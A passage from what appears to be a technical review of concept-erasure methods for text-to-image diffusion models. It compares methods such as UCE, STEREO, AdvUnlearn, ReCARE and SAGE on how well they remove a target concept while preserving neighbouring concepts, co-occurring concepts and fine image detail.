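2. Assume that this probability can't change by more than L times the distance that the activations move. To fall from 1 to ε, the activations must then move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Some prompts for other concepts have activations inside the target's region, so those activations have to move as well.
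4. If these make up a share κ of all prompts for other concepts, the average movement γ for other concepts satisfies γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε)/L.

If κ is above zero, perfect removal with no change elsewhere is impossible. Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174 from pairs of similar prompts. With ε = 0.05, the target's activations must move by at least 5.5. When they erased "horse" with six methods, the activations moved by an average of about 6 to 16, depending on the method. With TRuST, the average was 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for castles and cars.

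The fourth step is the weakest. It uses κ, a share of the target's region, where it needs a share of the prompts for other concepts. The proof assumes the second share is at least as large as the first, which doesn't fit the paper's own data. For "horse", κ is about 0.81, but only seven of the other 64 concepts in the main test vocabulary count as its neighbours, so if prompts are spread evenly over the 64, only about 11% concern a neighbour. The argument still holds with the true share in place of κ, but the guaranteed movement may be much smaller.

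L also caps only how much a picture can change when the activations move, and a changed picture of a donkey won't necessarily look worse.

The proof doesn't depend on whether training used images or prompts. If its assumptions hold, the limit applies to gradient ascent and preference optimisation as much as to UCE. It doesn't apply to a filter that blocks finished images, because such a filter doesn't change the activations.

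### Thirteen methods and their neighbours

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five targets: dog (κ = 0.89), bear (0.82), horse (0.81), cat (0.77) and castle (0.27). They used direct prompts, indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", and prompts for neighbouring concepts. A CLIP classifier labelled the pictures. The table shows averages for eight of the methods. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts that bring the concept back, and SEOT changes the prompt's embedding at generation time.

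| Method | Target removed, direct prompts | Target recovered, indirect prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| SAeUron (four targets) | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

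None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90% on removal and above 80% on neighbours. TRuST came closest, with 94.2% on removal and 76.4% on neighbours. The methods did much less damage to unrelated concepts such as cactus and jellyfish, and twelve kept more than 85% of them.

These results are hard to interpret because of how the study defines a neighbour. The neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all dogs. STEREO kept only 1.8% of them. The study counts this as severe damage, but anyone who wanted to remove dogs would call it success. ESD removed "snake" in 97.9% of pictures and kept 81.3% of its neighbours, but these include cobras and pythons, which are snakes. Part of the measured trade-off therefore reflects disagreement about what the target includes.

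Some of the overlap involves different animals. Donkeys cover 41% of the horse region, and zebras cover 30%. Castle is also a clearer test, because its neighbours include palaces and cathedrals. AdvUnlearn and STEREO both removed castles completely, but AdvUnlearn kept 83.1% of the neighbours and STEREO kept only 32.0%, so most of STEREO's damage in that case was avoidable.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether damage grows with κ. STEREO kept 32.0% of neighbours when the target was castle and 1.8% when it was dog, which has a higher κ. Across five further targets, with κ ranging from 0.37 (snake) to 0.83 (car), the average share kept by four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

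For a more direct test, they measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations, and found the movement almost proportional to κ. But they measured movement in one layer and κ in another, and the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. The near-proportionality disappears when κ is taken from the layer where they measured movement. There, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, yet STEREO moved cat's neighbours three times as far as castle's.

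The evidence on newer models is limited. On SDXL, ESD kept 90.9% of neighbours with cat as the target, 85.0% with castle and 77.1% with dog, which is the order κ predicts. On FLUX, it kept only 36% to 41% for the same three targets, though at least 95% of unrelated concepts survived. The researchers couldn't measure κ reliably on FLUX. They tested only objects and animals, so the size of any limit for nudity, violence or painting styles is unknown.

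### Minimising change subject to a bound

Most methods add a forgetting loss to a retention loss and adjust their weights by trial and error. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, instead fix how much the model must forget and look for the smallest change that achieves it. Let q, u and p be the distributions of the original model's pictures, the unwanted pictures and the new model's pictures.

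For concepts, they minimise KL(p ‖ q) subject to KL(p ‖ u) ≥ b. Both divergences average over pictures from the new model. With a single concept, the solution is a ratio:

p(x) ∝ q(x)^(1+η) / u(x)^η

This has the same form as ESD's target, except that the bound b determines η.

For data, they reverse the divergences and minimise KL(q ‖ p) subject to KL(u ‖ p) ≥ b. These average over the pictures to keep and the pictures to forget, so the developer needs only example images and no model of the concept. The solution is a difference:

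p(x) ∝ q(x) − λ · u(x)

SISS subtracts the forget set in a similar way. The difference can't be negative for any picture, which limits λ, whereas plain gradient ascent has no such limit.

Their third version limits how typical the new model's pictures are of the unwanted concept. It minimises KL(p ‖ q) while keeping the average of u(x), over pictures from p, below a bound. The solution is

p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(−λ · u(x))

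To see how the three formulas differ, suppose a model draws only horses, donkeys and teapots, and sometimes draws a donkey when prompted for a horse. The strengths below are chosen so that each formula cuts horses to 6%.

| Distribution | Horses | Donkeys | Teapots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, q | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Pictures for "horse", u | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Ratio | 6% | 12% | 82% |
| Difference | 6% | 35% | 59% |
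| Exponential | 6% | 30% | 64% |

If only the horses had changed, donkeys would make up 40% and teapots 54%. All three formulas remove some donkeys, because u includes donkeys. The ratio removes the most, because dividing by the tiny value of u for teapots makes teapots far more common. Khalafi and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simple mixture of three clusters, where the ratio pushed the two retained clusters away from the removed one and the exponential formula didn't.

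A model can have a large KL divergence from u and still draw many horses. In the example, the original model's divergence is already 1.32, although it draws horses 30% of the time. The ratio raises the divergence to 3.40, mainly by adding teapots. The third version's bound is closer to what a developer wants to control.

The method alternates between training the model with the current weights on forgetting and adjusting those weights, raising the weight for any target that hasn't met its bound and lowering it for any that has exceeded it. This helps most when some targets are harder to forget than others. In a test with three celebrity faces, the constrained model stayed closer to the original than one trained with equal weights, at the same similarity to the least forgotten face. In another test, the third version removed horses from pictures of cowboys and changed the cowboys less than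 an ESD-style target did.

Bounds don't remove the trade-off, however. Under suitable conditions, some set of fixed weights would give the same solution, so the advantage of using bounds is in finding those weights. The formulas also describe an ideal distribution that a real network can only approximate. Khalafi and colleagues expect the approximation to be worst when the bound is strict or the retained and unwanted concepts are highly entangled.

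### Harmless things that appear alongside the concept

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that unlearning can also remove concepts that often appear with the target. For example, unlearning nudity can remove people, and unlearning Van Gogh can remove stars, which appear in *The Starry Night*. Tests that use everyday captions may not reveal this loss.

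The CARE score measures how well an unlearned model can still draw one companion concept for each target: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh and "freshwater" for tench. The model generates pictures from prompts that name the companion, and CLIP compares each picture with the companion's name and 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of pictures for which the companion ranks first. Across methods and targets, it correlated at 0.905 with counts by human evaluators.

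The table gives results for nudity. The attack learns a new token from a few pictures of the concept.

| Method | Nudity under attack | FID | CARE score for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 56.8% | 14.12 | 0.97 |
| ESD | 53.4% | 13.75 | 0.89 |
| AGE | 27.3% | 11.25 | 0.79 |
| AdvUnlearn | 65.5% | 15.53 | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 19.6% | 17.83 | 0.11 |
| ReCARE | 11.1% | 13.85 | 0.94 |

FID barely reflects losses this large. In the clearest case, MACE had an FID of 12.60 after removing Van Gogh's style, better than the unedited model's, even though its CARE score for stars had fallen from 0.89 to 0.05.

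Kim and colleagues' method, ReCARE, looks for the companions automatically. It collects the words that CLIP matches most often to pictures of the target, groups them, and discards the groups closest to and furthest from the target. It then trains the model to keep its original output for the remaining words. For nudity, the whole process takes about 30 minutes. ReCARE resisted attacks and preserved companions better than both AdvUnlearn and STEREO, so stronger removal doesn't always do more damage to companions.

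The exact scores depend on the model that ranks the names, so some caution is warranted. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model, AdvUnlearn's score for "person" rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of all and above the unedited model's 0.47. These figures contradict their claims that AdvUnlearn remained the weakest and that the ranking was stable. The human counts are better evidence that companions disappear.

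### Details that FID and CLIP score miss

A model can draw an attractive vase of flowers but get the vase's colour or the number of flowers wrong. FID doesn't measure such details, and CLIP score often misses them. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) therefore tested safety-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on TIFA, a benchmark with about 4,000 prompts and over 25,000 questions about objects, colours, counts and positions. A vision-language model answers the questions from the pictures, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. They also used GenEval, which includes prompts for two objects at once.

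In the table, "attack success" is the average share of unsafe prompts, most of them written to defeat safeguards, that produced nudity.

| Method | Attack success | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | Two objects correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 34.9% |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 30.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 20.5% |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 17.2% |
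| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 27.5% |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 8.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 9.2% |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 34.4% |

DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones, is the best example of a loss that FID does not detect. Its FID is better than the original model's, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower, and its score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. For MACE and SafeCLIP, FID already indicated a problem.

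Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. They measured the spread of prompt embeddings as their average squared distance from the mean. The spread fell to 80% of its original value after DES and to 72% after AdvUnlearn. The prompts' nearest neighbours also changed. When distinct prompts move closer together, the image network has less information to distinguish "two dogs" from "three dogs". Within DES, the categories whose embeddings contracted most also lost most on TIFA (a correlation of −0.86 between remaining spread and loss).

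Their own method, SAGE, adds two penalties to DES to test this explanation. One applies when the spread falls below its original value, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5. The similarity penalty alone raised it to 76.0, though slightly more attacks succeeded, and the two together gave 75.4. Most of the damage from DES was therefore avoidable. The explanation can't apply to every method in the table, since MACE and RECE edit the image network's cross-attention and leave the text encoder unchanged.

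### Erasing tens or hundreds of concepts

When developers erase many similar concepts, the edit acts most strongly on the features those concepts share. In UCE, this happens because each erased embedding c adds the matrix ccᵀ to a sum. If n embeddings have length 1 and the cosine between any two is r, the sum has strength 1 + (n − 1)r along their shared direction and 1 − r along the directions that distinguish them. With r = 0.5, the strengths are 1.5 and 0.5 for two celebrities, and 25.5 and 0.5 for 50. Erasing 50 celebrities therefore acts mainly on their shared property of being people.

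Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show this effect with pictures in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. As they erased more celebrities, Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing an ordinary person. Their method, SuPLoRA, uses a language model to group the targets under broader concepts, such as celebrities under "person" and macaws and eagles under "bird". Each group shares one adapter, so storage grows with the number of groups rather than the number of targets.

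An adapter changes a layer's output from Wh to Wh + ABh, where h is the input and A and B are small matrices. SuPLoRA freezes B so that Bh is zero for inputs in the directions that represent the broader concept, which means training A can't change the output for those inputs. Tu and colleagues report a better balance between removal and image quality than earlier methods when they erased celebrities, objects and pornography together. However, the adapter can't remove anything about a celebrity that lies in the protected directions.

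*Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaPre, which calculates the edit directly, as UCE does. It reduces the influence of directions that many targets share, and uses mutual information to find the output channels that best indicate whether a prompt names a target. Finally, it moves the weights back towards their original overall structure. ScaPre erased 50 concepts in 120 seconds, and Deng and colleagues report that it can erase up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method before image quality becomes unacceptable.

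ScaPre's main equation, as printed, can't be the whole calculation. If the replacement output for the targets is zero, which the paper describes as a common choice, the only solution is a weight matrix of zeros, and prompts would have no effect on the images. The code presumably solves for something else, such as a change to the original weights.

AlignGuard covers 723 concepts, but many of them fall into the same few unsafe categories, and it doesn't have to erase some concepts while preserving similar ones. Erasing 723 celebrities while preserving all the others would probably be harder.

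### Different kinds of damage

Plain gradient ascent tends to ruin image quality in general. Preference optimisation mostly avoids this, although DUO did poorly at preserving celebrities and styles close to the target. Redirecting prompts can preserve neighbouring concepts well, as UCE does, but often removes the target less thoroughly. Suppressing features can leave artefacts where the object would have been, and retraining the text encoder can make the model miss counts and colours specified in unrelated prompts.

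The tests by Wang and colleagues allow a limited comparison, at similar levels of removal, between methods that train on example images and methods that do not. SalUn and EraseDiff train on example images, although neither uses plain gradient ascent or preference pairs. SalUn removed the target in 93.7% of pictures and kept 58.4% of neighbours, whereas TRuST removed it in 94.2% and kept 76.4%. EraseDiff and ESD both removed the target in about 80% of pictures, but EraseDiff kept 73.4% of neighbours and ESD kept 80.6%. The methods that train on images lost more neighbours in both comparisons, but results varied widely between targets, and some of the lost neighbours were examples of the target itself.

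The methods rank differently when the test measures concepts that accompany the removed one. After removing tench, SalUn scored 0.96 for freshwater, EraseDiff 0.93 and ESD 0.83. With all three, a learned token still produced the fish in at least 87% of pictures, so the methods may have preserved freshwater partly because they removed little.

The main comparisons of neighbours, companions and fine detail do not include plain gradient ascent, DUO or AlignGuard. When the target is nudity, DUO's image pairs should help preserve the model's ability to generate people, since both images in a pair show a person, but its CARE and TIFA scores are unknown.
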